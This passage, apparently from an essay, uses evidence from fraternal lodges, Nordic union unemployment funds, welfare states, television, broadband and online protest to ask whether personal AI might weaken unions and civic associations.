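Beito's explanation fits the largest orders badly. Emery (2000), reviewing Beito's book in *Fraternal Societies*, notes that the Knights of Pythias stopped requiring their lodges to provide a fixed sick benefit in the 1890s. The Odd Fellows had called sick pay their "distinguishing characteristic" in 1863, but they let its value erode for at least three decades and dropped the requirement in 1925. Americans had no government health insurance at the time. Emery thinks Beito was misled by relying on the records of life insurance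 orders after the First World War, which his explanation fits better.

Downing puts much of the blame on how the lodges financed life insurance. Under the usual "assessment" plan, an order kept little in reserve and charged its members to pay death benefits. This was cheap while the members were young. As they aged, the charges rose, and healthy young men had reason to join a newer order instead. From 1912, states began forcing the orders to hold proper reserves, and their insurance stopped being competitive. Employers had also begun to buy group policies for their workers.

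American lodges are weak evidence that members leave associations when the state provides the same benefits. In the largest orders, mutual aid benefits were failing before the government offered an alternative, and the Odd Fellows turned to running homes for orphans and the elderly instead.

### How the Ghent system held members

Union unemployment insurance is a cleaner test, because governments changed it at known dates while much else stayed the same. Under the Ghent system, the government subsidises unemployment funds run by unions, and workers pay a monthly fee to belong to a fund. If a member loses her job, the fund pays her a benefit linked to her earnings, which in Finland is considerably more than the basic state allowance. The law lets workers join a fund without joining the union, but many have thought of the two as a package.

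The system also works indirectly, as Kjellberg (2025) explains in *Changes in union density in the Nordic countries*. A union with more members can more easily set up a workplace branch, and the branch's representatives then recruit their colleagues. In a 2019 Norwegian survey, 40% of union members said that a representative or colleague at work had recruited them, and only 25% had joined on their own initiative.

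Unemployment makes the insurance more valuable, and union membership used to rise when unemployment did. Between 1990 and 1993, Finnish unemployment rose from 3.1% to 16.5%, and union density rose by seven percentage points. Norway has no Ghent system, and about half its employees belong to unions, compared with 68% in Sweden in 2023. The difference is in the private sector, where density was 38% in Norway and 64% in Sweden. Public employees, who usually have less reason to fear losing their jobs, joined at almost the same rate in both countries.

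### Finland's independent fund

Finnish employers wanted an unemployment fund independent of unions, and one called YTK opened in 1992. It charged considerably less than a union did. Its share of the labour force grew from 0.7% in its first year to 9.2% in 2004, according to Eurofound's *Independent unemployment insurance fund 'undermining unions'* (2005). In 2000 its members tended to be young, earn above-average pay and work in private services in the south of the country.

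Böckerman and Uusitalo (2006), in *Union Membership and the Erosion of the Ghent System*, used data on individual workers to study why Finnish union density had fallen by more than ten percentage points in less than ten years. Changes in the workforce and the labour market explained about a quarter of the fall. They concluded that the main cause was YTK, and that the fall came from people born after the early 1960s, who were less inclined to join. A change in young people's attitudes could produce much the same pattern, but about half of the people who moved into YTK in the 1990s came directly from unions, which is harder to explain if the new fund made no difference. The economy also mattered, since Eurofound reports that density recovered from 79% to 83% in 2001, after the dot-com crash, while YTK was still growing.

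The share of Finnish workers in unions fell during the 1990s mainly because the workforce grew while the number of members hardly changed. Estimates of this early fall vary by survey. Kjellberg (2026) shows a modest drop from 78% in 1993 to 73% in 2010, then a steep one to 51% in 2024. YTK now covers one Finnish employee in five. We would expect the decline to start slowly if older members stayed while many new workers never joined. If personal AI has a similar effect, union membership could look healthy for years while fewer people in their first jobs sign up.

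### Sweden's fee rise

In January 2007 a new centre-right government in Sweden sharply raised the fees for unemployment funds and abolished the tax relief on fees and union dues. Most workers went from paying 54 to 63 kronor a month after tax relief (about €6 to €7) to paying 330 to 365 kronor (about €36 to €40). Union density fell from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008, and unions lost 245,000 members (Kjellberg, *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007*, 2011). Density had already fallen by two points over the previous two years, so the reform probably accounts for about four points of the six-point fall.

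Fees then diverged between occupations because the government tied each fund's fee more closely to unemployment among its members. By July 2009, the fund for university graduates was again charging 90 kronor, as it had before the reform, while hotel and restaurant workers were paying 430. From 2006 to 2010, union density fell by four percentage points among white-collar workers and by eight among blue-collar workers. Among blue-collar hotel and restaurant staff, it fell from 52% to 36%.

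Individual unions followed the same pattern. The Municipal Workers' Union cut its fund fee by a third in July 2008 and lost 3% of its members that year, down from 6% in 2007. The Hotel and Restaurant Workers' Union had to raise its fee and lost 15% of its members in 2008, after losing 19% in 2007.

According to Eurofound's *Trade unions take action to counter membership decline*, the employers' confederation replied that the fees were only part of the explanation, since people could belong to a union without belonging to its insurance fund. White-collar unions already let members drop the insurance and stay in the union, yet white-collar density fell by four percentage points in 2007. Many members evidently did not think the union's cause was worth the dues without the insurance.

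Unlike Finland, Sweden had no cheaper rival to the union funds, since its one independent fund charged more than almost all of them. The Swedish reform is therefore better evidence of how members respond when a private benefit becomes poor value than of how they respond when somebody else supplies it. It also shows that governments can weaken unions without restricting them. Bandau (2017) argues that legislation under right-wing governments weakened the Ghent system more than structural change did.

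The government returned fees to about their old level in 2014, but union density among blue-collar workers kept falling, from 64% in 2015 to 58% in 2023. Temporary contracts and a growing number of recent immigrants in low-paid service jobs explain part of this. The loss of elected representatives, who recruit members, may explain more. Swedish unions had about 360,000 of them in the mid-1990s and 278,000 in 2023, according to Kjellberg's *Den svenska modellen 2026*. A temporary fall in membership can therefore do lasting damage.

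Many white-collar unions have replaced the old package with insurance for earnings above the ceiling on state unemployment benefit, available only to people who belong to both the union and its fund. Union density among private-sector white-collar workers reached a record 70% in 2025. Unions of low-paid workers can't easily copy this, because few of their members earn enough to reach the ceiling. The contrast fits Olson's by-product theory well.

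### Whether welfare states crowd out association

If public benefits generally removed people's reasons to associate, generous welfare states should have less social capital. *The social capital of European welfare states* (Arts and van Oorschot, 2005) tested this idea across Europe and did not find the general crowding out it predicts. Sweden and Denmark are obvious difficulties for the idea because they have both large welfare states and high union membership.

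Later work found effects in both directions. *The welfare state and social capital in Europe* uses a statistical model of data from the 1990s and 2000s to separate a welfare state's generosity from its size. Social capital was higher where welfare was more generous and somewhat lower where the welfare state was larger, and the link with generosity was much stronger. Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen combined figures on social spending with surveys of volunteering, and found that where governments spent more on welfare, fewer people volunteered for causes such as health, poverty and housing (described in Norton 2011, *Crowding out and in*). These causes overlap most with what a welfare state does, so state welfare may replace some volunteering, but mainly in the areas it covers.

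This evidence comes largely from comparisons between countries, which make it hard to tell how welfare affects trust, because people who trust one another may be more willing to vote for generous benefits.

Reeskens and van Oorschot (2014), in *European feelings of deprivation amidst the financial crisis*, found that people in more generous welfare states drew on their social networks less for resources because they were less deprived. This resembles Brandtzaeg's argument that chatbots reduce people's need for weak ties. People can ask less of their neighbours and clubs while still trusting those neighbours and belonging to as many clubs as before.

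### Benefits that drew people into politics

Some public benefits seem to have made people more active. The G.I. Bill of 1944 paid for American veterans of the Second World War to attend college or train for a trade, and 51% of them, or 7.8 million, did so. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler compared them with veterans who had not used these benefits. The users reported involvement in 50% more civic associations and were significantly more active in politics (*How the G.I. Bill Built the Middle Class and Enhanced Democracy*). In *Bringing the State Back In to Civic Engagement*, Mettler (2002) considers two ways a programme could do this, by giving people resources such as education and by changing how they see their place as citizens.

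*No Soldier Left Behind*, in the Claremont Review of Books, objects that everyone who used the benefits had also served in the military. Military service might explain why that generation joined so much, but it can't explain a difference between two groups of veterans. Self-selection is a more serious problem, because veterans chose whether to go to college, and the ones who went may already have been more energetic or sociable.

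Richer people usually take a larger part in politics, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found the reverse among older Americans when the issue was Social Security, the public pension. Those on lower incomes, who depended on it more, were more likely to vote, donate money and especially write letters with the programme in mind.

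In the 1950s, when Social Security was modest and reached only a fraction of older Americans, they took part in politics less than younger people did. Better health and education could account for some of the later increase, but they would not readily explain why poorer pensioners wrote more letters than richer ones about Social Security in particular. The programme gave retired people income and free time, and it gave parties and interest groups a large number of voters who all stood to lose the same benefit.

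### Conditions that separate the cases

State benefits sometimes weakened groups and sometimes strengthened them, so it matters who provides a benefit, whether its recipients meet, and whether they share an interest in defending it.

| Benefit | Who provided it | Did recipients meet? | Interest in defending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British sickness insurance, 1911–48 | The state, through societies that workers chose | At lodges, though few went | Shared by everyone in the scheme |
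| Finland's YTK fund | A fund outside the unions | Not through the fund | Mostly in keeping fees low |
| G.I. Bill education | The government, through colleges and training courses | Yes, in class | Little once they had finished |
| Social Security | The government | Not in order to collect it | Strong, and lasting for life |
| Personal AI | Mostly companies outside the group | No | In cheap access, though users can switch |

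Personal AI most closely resembles YTK, because companies with no connection to unions sell it cheaply and nobody has to join anything to use it. But it competes with the help unions give in disputes with employers, rather than with their insurance, and a chatbot can supply only some of that help. In a Swedish survey that Kjellberg cites, members ranked such help as their main reason for joining, ahead of either kind of insurance. Norwegian members gave a very similar answer.

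Danish workers can buy individual help without collective bargaining from "alternative" unions, which offer assistance in disputes, insurance and access to an unemployment fund. These unions are cheap because they have no workplace representatives and generally sign no industry-wide agreements. At the end of 2023 they had almost 387,000 members, a fifth of all union members in Denmark. Danish union density fell from 74% in 2000 to 68% in 2023 with these unions included, and from 72% to 54% without them. Someone looking only at total membership would miss most of the loss in bargaining strength. Personal AI could produce a similar shift, except that its users would not appear in the union figures at all. Unions could avoid some of this by supplying AI themselves, as the friendly societies did with state insurance.

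Unlike students on the G.I. Bill, chatbot users do not meet one another through the service. Pensioners did not have to meet to collect Social Security either, but organisers could easily work out who they were and what they wanted. A union would find it much harder to identify chatbot users who share a complaint.

A shared interest also does less to make people organise when they can protect themselves by leaving. Pensioners could not take their Social Security to another provider, so they had to defend it. When fees for Sweden's unemployment funds rose, workers all lost money, but each could stop paying immediately, and the funds lost more than 460,000 members in two years. Chatbot users can leave just as easily. A law restricting every assistant would give them a much stronger reason to organise, but they would then be on the same side as the AI companies.

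## Television, broadband and social ties, 1950 to 2022

Television competed with associations by offering entertainment at home during the hours when lodges and committees met. Unlike the insurance funds, it did not offer insurance, and it did not take up grievances. Personal AI can compete both as a service and as entertainment, since the same chatbot may explain a contract and provide an evening's entertainment. The history of television and the internet therefore bears on whether people join less when they have something easier to do with their time, which the history of insurance cannot test.

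### Putnam's case against television

*Bowling Alone* (Putnam, 1995) reported that membership of American parent-teacher associations fell from more than 12 million in 1964 to about 5 million in 1982, before recovering to about 7 million. The title refers to a decline in league bowling. Between 1980 and 1993, the number of Americans who bowled rose by 10%, but the number who bowled in leagues, on teams that met every week, fell by 40%.

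Critics replied that people had moved to other groups, such as Alcoholics Anonymous, or now met while watching their children's football matches. Putnam looked for more data, and said in CommonWealth Beacon's *Robert Putnam on the decline of civic life* that his original article's only error was underestimating the change.

In *Tuning In, Tuning Out*, Putnam (1995) considered possible causes of the decline in civic engagement, including longer working hours, women's employment and people moving house, and settled on television. About 10% of American homes had a set in 1950 and about 90% had one by 1959. In Prospect's *Who killed civic America?* (1996), Putnam stressed that Americans who came of age during the Depression and the Second World War took a much larger part in community life than later generations. These Americans had grown up without television, and among people of the same age,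 education and income, heavy viewers belonged to fewer groups and trusted others less than light viewers. In his book *Bowling Alone* (2000), Putnam attributed perhaps a quarter of the decline to electronic entertainment and perhaps half to younger generations replacing older ones, with some overlap.

Putnam knew that the correlation between watching television and joining fewer groups is weak evidence of cause, because people may watch television because they have nowhere to go in the evening. Olken (2009) points out in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* that the causal evidence in Putnam's book came from one study of three isolated Canadian communities in the 1970s. Shah (1998) questioned Putnam's decision to blame television as a whole, since programmes and viewers' reasons for watching them vary so much.

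### Skocpol's explanation

The sociologist Theda Skocpol thought Putnam had looked at the wrong people, arguing in *Diminished Democracy* (2003) that leaders had abandoned the old associations before ordinary members did. For about a century the largest American associations had been federations with local, state and national branches that brought together people of different classes, though often only white people or only men. A lawyer with political ambitions would join the Elks or the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, because rising through its offices gave him a following. Skocpol found that Massachusetts state senators used to list such memberships in their official biographies and largely stopped doing so after the 1960s.

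She gave several reasons. The civil rights and women's movements discredited associations that excluded people, and the Vietnam War made veterans' groups less attractive to the young. Foundation grants, direct mail and a growing number of congressional staff to lobby also let a small office of lawyers and researchers in Washington influence a law by itself. The "members" of these offices usually only posted a cheque.

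Putnam describes Americans who stopped taking part in civic groups, while Skocpol describes leaders who no longer needed them to. Television is a poor explanation for the leaders' departure, because educated people generally watch less of it. Skocpol's account also suggests that AI could weaken membership regardless of what the public wants. An advocacy group that uses AI agents to draft briefs and answer supporters' letters needs fewer volunteers, so its staff have less reason to recruit them.

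### Television and American voters

Both explanations can be partly right. Economists have tested how much television contributed by comparing places that received it at different times. The evidence is clearer when places differed in reception for reasons unrelated to how sociable their residents were.

Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used two interruptions to the spread of American television. The government banned new stations during the Second World War, and from September 1948 to April 1952 regulators stopped issuing licences while they fixed interference between stations. Big cities got television first, but their signals also reached farming counties up to about 100 miles away. Gentzkow could therefore compare rural counties that got television early, because they happened to be near a large city, with similar counties that got it later. He followed about 3,000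 counties from 1940 to the early 1970s.

Gentzkow estimated that television reduced turnout in midterm congressional elections by about two percentage points a decade. In presidential years the estimated effect was about a third as large and could have been zero. His preferred model, which lets the effect vary between counties and over time, implies that by 1970 television had lowered midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 points, half of the fall between the 1950s and the 1980s and 1990s. Other reasonable models gave estimates from 4.1 to 9.5 points, and he advised great caution about the size of the effect.

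The likely reason was that television displaced newspapers and radio, which carried more politics. Until 1963 the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes. In a 1952 national survey, people in counties with television were 11 percentage points less likely than similar people elsewhere to have read about the campaign in a newspaper, and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Before the election, they were also 25 points less likely to be able to name a House candidate they planned to vote for. They were no worse at naming candidates for senator or governor, whose statewide races television stations could cover more easily.

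Radio seems to have had the opposite effect. Gentzkow cites research by David Strömberg that found higher turnout in elections for governor where more households had radios in the 1930s. People can read a newspaper while the radio is on, and radio brought news to rural areas that had little. So a new medium's effect on politics depends a lot on which source of information it replaces.

### Television in Indonesian villages

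Putnam was concerned with more regular participation than voting, which takes an hour every couple of years. Benjamin Olken, an economist at MIT, studied participation in community groups in more than 600 villages in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. Mountains block television signals, so neighbouring villages often received different numbers of channels. Olken compared villages within the same district and checked that reception was largely unrelated to the groups that existed there in 1990, before private television arrived.

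These villages had one association for every fifteen adults, including prayer groups, savings clubs and teams that repaired paths. The average adult went to nearly one meeting a week. Television and radio signals tended to be strong in the same places, and with each extra channel people spent 14 more minutes a day watching and listening. In reports from the heads of the hamlets, each extra channel also meant about 7% fewer groups in the village and 11% lower attendance per adult. When Olken asked villagers themselves, they reported taking part in about 4% fewer kinds of group per extra channel. They also reported attending fewer meetings, but the estimate of that fall was too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

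Neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteer work parties declined most, while religious groups in these villages barely changed. Savings clubs became 14% less common with each additional channel, so people lost a financial service as well as company. Villagers did not replace meetings with informal visits, which if anything also became less frequent.

Only 25% of villagers said that people in general could be trusted, and an extra channel also reduced this share by 3.6 percentage points. Trust in people from the same neighbourhood hardly changed. Olken then repeated the analysis with national surveys from before and after private television arrived, and found that each new channel reduced the share of people active in any of six kinds of organisation by 2.4 points, from an average of 54%.

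He could also examine whether villages with fewer groups were worse run, because all of them were building a road with money from the same government programme. Observers attended the meetings at which villagers planned the road and reviewed the spending, and engineers later dug samples from the finished road to estimate its actual cost. Each extra television channel reduced attendance at the meetings by about 3%, with the largest fall among village officials and other local leaders. But just as many people spoke, corruption came up about as often, and the meetings were no less likely to take serious action over it. On average, about a quarter of the reported spending was missing. Villages with more channels had no more missing than others, and in some versions of the analysis they had slightly less.

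### Entertainment television in Italy

In Italy, researchers can separate the effects of entertainment television from those of news, because Silvio Berlusconi's network, Mediaset, broadcast soap operas, cartoons and quiz shows in the 1980s and had no news programmes until 1991. Its signal reached about half of the population in 1985, mostly through transmitters taken over from local stations, and almost everybody by 1990. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared nearby towns with stronger and weaker signals in 1985, using the shape of the terrain much as Olken did.

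A television signal one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between towns, raised the vote for Berlusconi's party by about 0.85 percentage points in 1994, when he first ran. The effect lasted five elections. It disappeared in 2013, when towns with stronger signals gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party led by a comedian.

The effect on civic life depended on age. Among people who were under ten in 1985, a stronger signal lowered the chance of belonging to any voluntary association in adulthood, including unions and parties, by 10 percentage points, and of being interested in politics by nearly 13 points. They also scored worse on adult tests of numeracy and literacy. The signal had no clear effect on membership among people who were older in 1985, though those over 55 became loyal viewers and later watched Mediaset's pro-Berlusconi news. The effects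 on children are large given that a stronger signal meant only a few extra years of cartoons, and the estimates for single age groups are imprecise, but the 2019 published version reached the same conclusions.

Turnout did not fall in the Italian towns with stronger Mediaset signals, so people there apparently kept voting even as they lost interest in politics and associations. Mediaset competed mainly with a public broadcaster that already reached the whole country, while early American television had drawn people away from local newspapers.

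### The internet paradox

In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh computers and internet access and tracked what they did online. *Internet paradox* (Kraut and colleagues, 1998) reports on 169 people in 73 households over their first one to two years online. Heavier users talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink slightly and became somewhat lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people used the internet largely to communicate, which normally does them good.

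Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001) recalled in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* that the researchers had described the effects of internet use as small but reliable. Newspapers reported the findings with less restraint, and parents worried. But the original study had no randomly chosen group that stayed offline, so something other than internet use might have made the heavy users lonelier.

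The same team followed up 208 of the participants three years after the study began. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut et al., 2002) reported that the harms had mostly gone, although Carnegie Mellon News (2001) noted that stress had risen with use. By then the heaviest users reported the most social contacts, according to Science News' *The Social Net*. In a new sample of 406 people who had just bought a computer or a television, internet use generally went with more communication and social involvement. Outgoing people and those with plenty of support benefited most, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse.

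Both the users and the internet had changed. In 1995 a newly connected family had few friends to email, but by 1998 many of their relatives and colleagues had email. *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* also cites such changes as a reason the early harms disappeared.

### Two accidents of the telephone network

Later studies of broadband had better comparisons because engineering decisions made for other purposes affected who could get it. After reunification, Germany's state telephone company laid optical fibre in parts of East Germany, expecting it to be the technology of the future. But the type it chose could not carry DSL, the standard form of broadband, which needed copper wire. Many households with newer lines therefore waited years longer for fast internet than households with old ones. *Surfing Alone?* (2014), by Stefan Bauernschuster, Oliver Falck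 and Ludger Woessmann, used this difference in access and found no evidence that broadband reduced social capital. Some measures improved, including children's social activities outside school.

In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (2022), Andrea Geraci and colleagues found that fast internet reduced some kinds of civic involvement in Britain. British broadband ran over a telephone network laid out in the 1930s, and its speed dropped quickly with distance from the local exchange. Using surveys that followed the same people from 2005 into the late 2010s, they estimated that living 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange reduced involvement in political parties by 19% and volunteering for social care organisations by more than 10%. Fast internet had no significant effect on how often people saw friends and family.

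Few Britons are active in a party, so a 19% reduction is a small share of the population. It could still be a serious loss for the parties, which depend on a few volunteers to knock on doors. Friendships stayed stable while participation fell, which matters for the argument about personal AI because a survey covering only loneliness or friends would have missed the decline.

### Networked individualism

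Barry Wellman, a Canadian sociologist, had an explanation for that combination before anyone measured it. Around 2000 he began to use the term "networked individualism" for a shift from groups to personal networks. In a village or a lodge, most people know one another, and belonging gives each member a set of contacts. In networked individualism, each person assembles her own contacts from work, family, old schools and hobbies, and most of those contacts never meet one another. Wellman thought cars, telephones and cheap flights had begun this shift long before the internet. Mobile phones took it further, because a caller now reached a person instead of a household.

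He did not regard this as a decline. People with such networks can have as many friends as their grandparents did and a wider range of acquaintances, and they are freer to avoid a bullying neighbour or a disapproving priest. But they have to maintain each tie themselves. Meetings are also harder to hold, because a person's contacts have little in common except knowing that person. Brandtzaeg's term "AI individualism" extends the idea to people who turn to AI for some of what these networks provided.

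Connecting people can also strengthen a group. In the late 1990s, Wellman and Keith Hampton studied a new Toronto suburb they called Netville. The developer had promised buyers a fast local network, but about 40% of the homes never got it. Connected residents knew about 25 neighbours by name, compared with 8 for the others. They also used the neighbourhood's email list to organise complaints to the developer about faults in their houses. One suburb is weak evidence, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. But a message to the list about a leaking basement reached neighbours with the same problem, which a complaint to a chatbot would not.

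### Why the findings differ

| Setting | What fell | What did not clearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| American counties, 1940 to early 1970s | Off-year turnout, newspaper and radio use, knowledge of local candidates | Presidential turnout |
| Javanese villages, 2003–04 | Number of groups, attendance, trust in people generally | Trust in neighbours, discussion at road meetings, honesty of road spending |
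| Italian towns with early Mediaset | Membership and interest in politics among people exposed as children | Turnout |
| Pittsburgh families, 1995–98 | Family conversation and social circles, at first | Social contact by the third year |
| German broadband, 2000s | None of the main measures | Social contact and civic activity |
| British broadband, 2005 to late 2010s | Party involvement, volunteering | Contact with friends and family |

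Some of these results look contradictory only because researchers measured different things. In *E-lections* (2014), Falck, Robert Gold and Stephan Heblich also studied German broadband and found that it slightly reduced turnout. So the internet could have reduced voting in a country without affecting friendships or volunteering. In Olken's survey, 99% of villagers said they had voted in the last parliamentary election, so turnout varied too little to help measure television's effects.

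The technologies also displaced different activities. An hour of television in 1950s America often replaced an hour with a newspaper or the radio, while in Java it replaced some of the many meetings people attended each week. In Germany, an hour online may have replaced an hour of television, which would do little harm to social life. The effect of personal AI will likewise depend on which activities it displaces.

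If the Italian results are right, the effect also depends on the age of the users. Adults who had already learned to run a meeting or join a party kept the habit, but some people who grew up with Mediaset never acquired it. As with Finland's unions, a loss confined to the young could take years to show up in membership figures.

### Early alarms and the quality of government

The reversal in Pittsburgh is a reason to be careful with early evidence about personal AI, since findings about chatbots from 2024 or 2025 could become outdated just as quickly. But email becomes more useful for keeping in touch when a user's friends get it, whereas a private assistant does not introduce her to anyone just because her colleagues have assistants too. For AI's effect on social ties to improve in the same way, people would have to start using it to find and organise one another. The British results also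 show that worries can fade and later prove partly justified, since participation fell a decade after Kraut's team had revised its findings.

Villages in Java lost groups and trust without losing more money from their road projects, so a fall in membership does not automatically lead to worse government. Olken's earlier experiment in the same villages suggests why. Encouraging more people to attend the meetings had little effect on the share of spending that went missing, but telling villages that government auditors would certainly check the project cut it by about eight percentage points. Outside inspection may also do more than broad participation in governing AI, since a regulator with skilled staff and access to the models could catch violations that even a large union's members would miss.

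But somebody has to create the regulator first. The road programme already required public meetings and paid for the inspections, so Olken's villagers did not have to campaign for either. Skocpol's history tells us more about how new protections come about. She credited much of the G.I. Bill's generosity to the American Legion, which drafted the original bill and used its branches across the country to press Congress to pass it. In her view, the professional groups that replaced such federations are good at advancing causes that matter to educated donors but less good at winning broad benefits for everyone else. If she is right, a country with few mass organisations might still require safety tests for powerful models while doing little for clerks whose employers use AI to monitor them.

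## Online protest and consumers who defend platforms, 2008 to 2022

In *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), the writer Clay Shirky argued that people could now act together in large numbers without building a federation like the American Legion. If he was right, a fall in membership in such organizations would matter much less for governing AI. But the phones and apps that made it easier to gather a crowd also let companies contact millions of customers directly, and some companies used this to fight regulation.

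### Organising without an organisation

Shirky argued that an organisation has to pay for offices, staff and meetings before it achieves anything, so it ignores tasks that are worth less than this overhead. Email and social networks let people take on such tasks themselves. One of his examples was how Boston's Catholics responded to reports that priests had abused children. Anger at a case in 1992 had faded, but in 2002 readers could forward newspaper articles to one another, and a group that started with about thirty people in a church basement had 25,000 members within months. The 2002 reporting was also far more damaging to the church, so email was not the only reason for the stronger response. Shirky thought acting as a group was still harder than sharing information, because a group has to make decisions that bind members who disagree.

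The political scientists Bennett and Segerberg (2012) named this kind of protest in *The Logic of Connective Action*. In connective action, people take part by sharing their own reasons and stories with their contacts, without having to adopt a group's identity or programme. The Occupy slogan "We are the 99 per cent" worked well for this because anybody could attach a personal story to it.

Spain's *indignados*, who protested against austerity in some 60 cities in May 2011, kept parties and unions at a distance. Only 13% of the organisations that participants associated with the protests offered any form of membership. Even so, six to eight million of Spain's 40 million people eventually took part. In London in 2009, a coalition that invited people to send their own message to world leaders drew 35,000 marchers, while one that demanded an end to capitalism drew about 5,000.

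Bennett and Segerberg replied to Olson that sharing can be its own reward, because friends respond to a post and pass it on. This is partly consistent with Olson's theory, since he already counted friends' respect as an incentive in small groups, and a social network joins millions of small groups together. Recognition from friends may well be enough to get someone to post or march, but it is less likely to persuade them to go a month without wages.

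### Evidence from Russia and Africa

In December 2011, Russians in many cities protested against fraud in parliamentary elections. Protests might have been more common in cities where more people used VKontakte (VK), the country's main social network, simply because those cities were younger or more political. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) used an accident of VK's history to separate its effect from such differences. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, first opened it to fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University, who brought in friends and relatives from home. Cities that happened to send many students there in Durov's years therefore began using VK earlier than cities that had sent them a few years before or after.

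The economists originally estimated that 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. They later found that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of their 625 cities. With the correct coordinates, the link between Durov's fellow students and VK use became too weak for the method to work. In their *Online Corrigendum* (2023), they attribute this to two control variables, the distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg, which were almost perfectly correlated. Using driving distances instead gives slightly smaller effects, of about 4.3 points and 18%, but the effect on the chance of a protest could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 12 points. Cities that sent more students in Durov's years still had more protests under either correction, so the main finding probably stands, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

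VK seems to have helped people who were already unhappy with the government arrange a time and place to protest. It did not turn people against the government, and support for the ruling party was, if anything, higher where more people used VK. Activists set up a VK group for almost every city that had a protest, and among larger cities, protests were smaller where users were divided between VK and Facebook. Private AI assistants would divide people even further.

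In *Social media and protest participation* (2023), the same economists caution that the protests surprised the Russian government, and that a government that expected protests could censor or manipulate what people see. Vladimir Putin still won the presidency three months later.

The effect of mobile phones on protest depended more on the economy. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) compared small areas across Africa from 1998 to 2012, when most coverage allowed little more than calls and texts. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in stormy areas, for reasons that should have little to do with politics. When a country's economic growth fell by four percentage points, protests rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. Phones made no difference in good times and, because most African economies were growing,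 had no effect on average.

In surveys, people were more likely to protest when more of their fellow citizens did, and this response appeared stronger among those with phones. Easier communication seems to have increased protest when people had a grievance and could tell that others shared it. The study also mentions that phones could reduce protest by improving people's lives enough to weaken the grievance. Personal AI might do the same.

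### Crowds that could not negotiate

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who took part in and studied many of these protests, argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that movements which grow quickly online often skip the work through which earlier movements learned to make decisions. Her main example is the 2013 occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul, which began as opposition to a plan to build on the park. In a survey of the protesters, 69% had first heard of the protest through social media, and only 21% had ties to a party or a non-governmental organisation.

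When the Turkish government offered to negotiate, the protesters had no recognised leaders to send, so the government chose whom to invite. It then offered to put the park's future to a vote. The protesters split into groups of several hundred and talked for about nine hours, but had no procedure for reaching a decision everyone would accept. Some took down their tents and others stayed, and while they were still divided, the police cleared the park. The park survived, at least for a time, but the ruling party won two major elections within a year, and many protesters felt they had failed to achieve their wider aims, better representation and less censorship.

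Tufekci calls this inability to change course a "tactical freeze", and contrasts Gezi with the boycott of segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 and 1956. Jo Ann Robinson, an English professor, spent a night with two students copying 52,000 leaflets, which the city's 68 black organisations helped to distribute. The boycotters then ran a car pool with about 325 cars for much of a year. This work required constant meetings, in which people learned whom they could trust and how to settle arguments, so they were able to adapt when the city changed its tactics. A hashtag and a shared spreadsheet would have been faster, but wouldn't have given anyone this practice. If AI agents take over such work, organisers could likewise save effort but miss out on the experience.

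According to a review in Jotwell, Tufekci thinks movements have power when they signal that they can win attention, disrupt business as usual or affect elections. Officials could once take a large march as evidence of months of organising, but now it may show only that a message spread.

A reviewer in Zeitschrift für Medienwissenschaft objects that the book generalises too far and never defines a social movement. The comparison with Montgomery is also uneven. The boycotters could appeal to federal courts, and a Supreme Court ruling ended bus segregation there, while the Gezi protesters faced a hostile government with few such checks. Tufekci acknowledges that leaderlessness has advantages too, since the government has no leaders to arrest or buy off. Her account of Gezi is still good evidence that a crowd can force a government to make an offer but be unable to respond to it. That would be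 a serious weakness in campaigns over AI, where a law or contract usually takes months of bargaining and someone must then check that companies comply.

### Customers as political allies

Easier mobilisation also helps companies. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) describe what they call platform power. Businesses have long influenced politicians by lobbying and by threatening to invest elsewhere. A platform such as Uber or Amazon can also rely on the many people who use it every day and don't want to lose it. Politicians hesitate to interfere with a service their voters depend on, even if the company never asks those voters for help.

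Users of a popular platform tend to see it as having freed them from bad taxis or expensive shops, so they are more inclined to side with its owner than electricity customers are to side with their supplier. Electricity customers also depend on the company, but they mostly want the government to hold prices down. Uber would add a button to its app that let riders object to a proposed rule with one tap. This overcame the free-rider problem, in which people leave protest to others, and kept Uber in control of what riders said. Google made a similar appeal to Australians over a law that would make it pay for news, according to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers rights in California*, an interview with Thelen.

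Culpepper and Thelen expect the alliance between platforms and consumers to break when people discover that a company's interests conflict with their own. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big internet companies, public anger helped strengthen Europe's privacy law. They also expect the alliance to break when people start to think about an issue as citizens instead of as customers. In Denmark, the country's largest union, 3F, paid for comic videos suggesting that Uber drivers evaded the taxes that fund nursing homes. The videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber left Denmark in 2017 after parliament tightened the taxi laws.

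Where a company's users vote also matters. Airbnb had less success than Uber in American cities because its guests mostly lived elsewhere. These cases illustrate the theory well but can't really test it, since Culpepper and Thelen chose them to develop the theory.

### Uber in New York, 2015 and 2018

In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of Uber and similar companies for about a year while New York studied their effect on traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed riders long waits or no cars and invited them to email the mayor and the city council. It also bought television advertisements and hired lobbyists, and Governor Andrew Cuomo took its side. The city dropped the cap in July. Riders probably helped defeat it, but Uber's spending and Cuomo's support make it hard to say how much.

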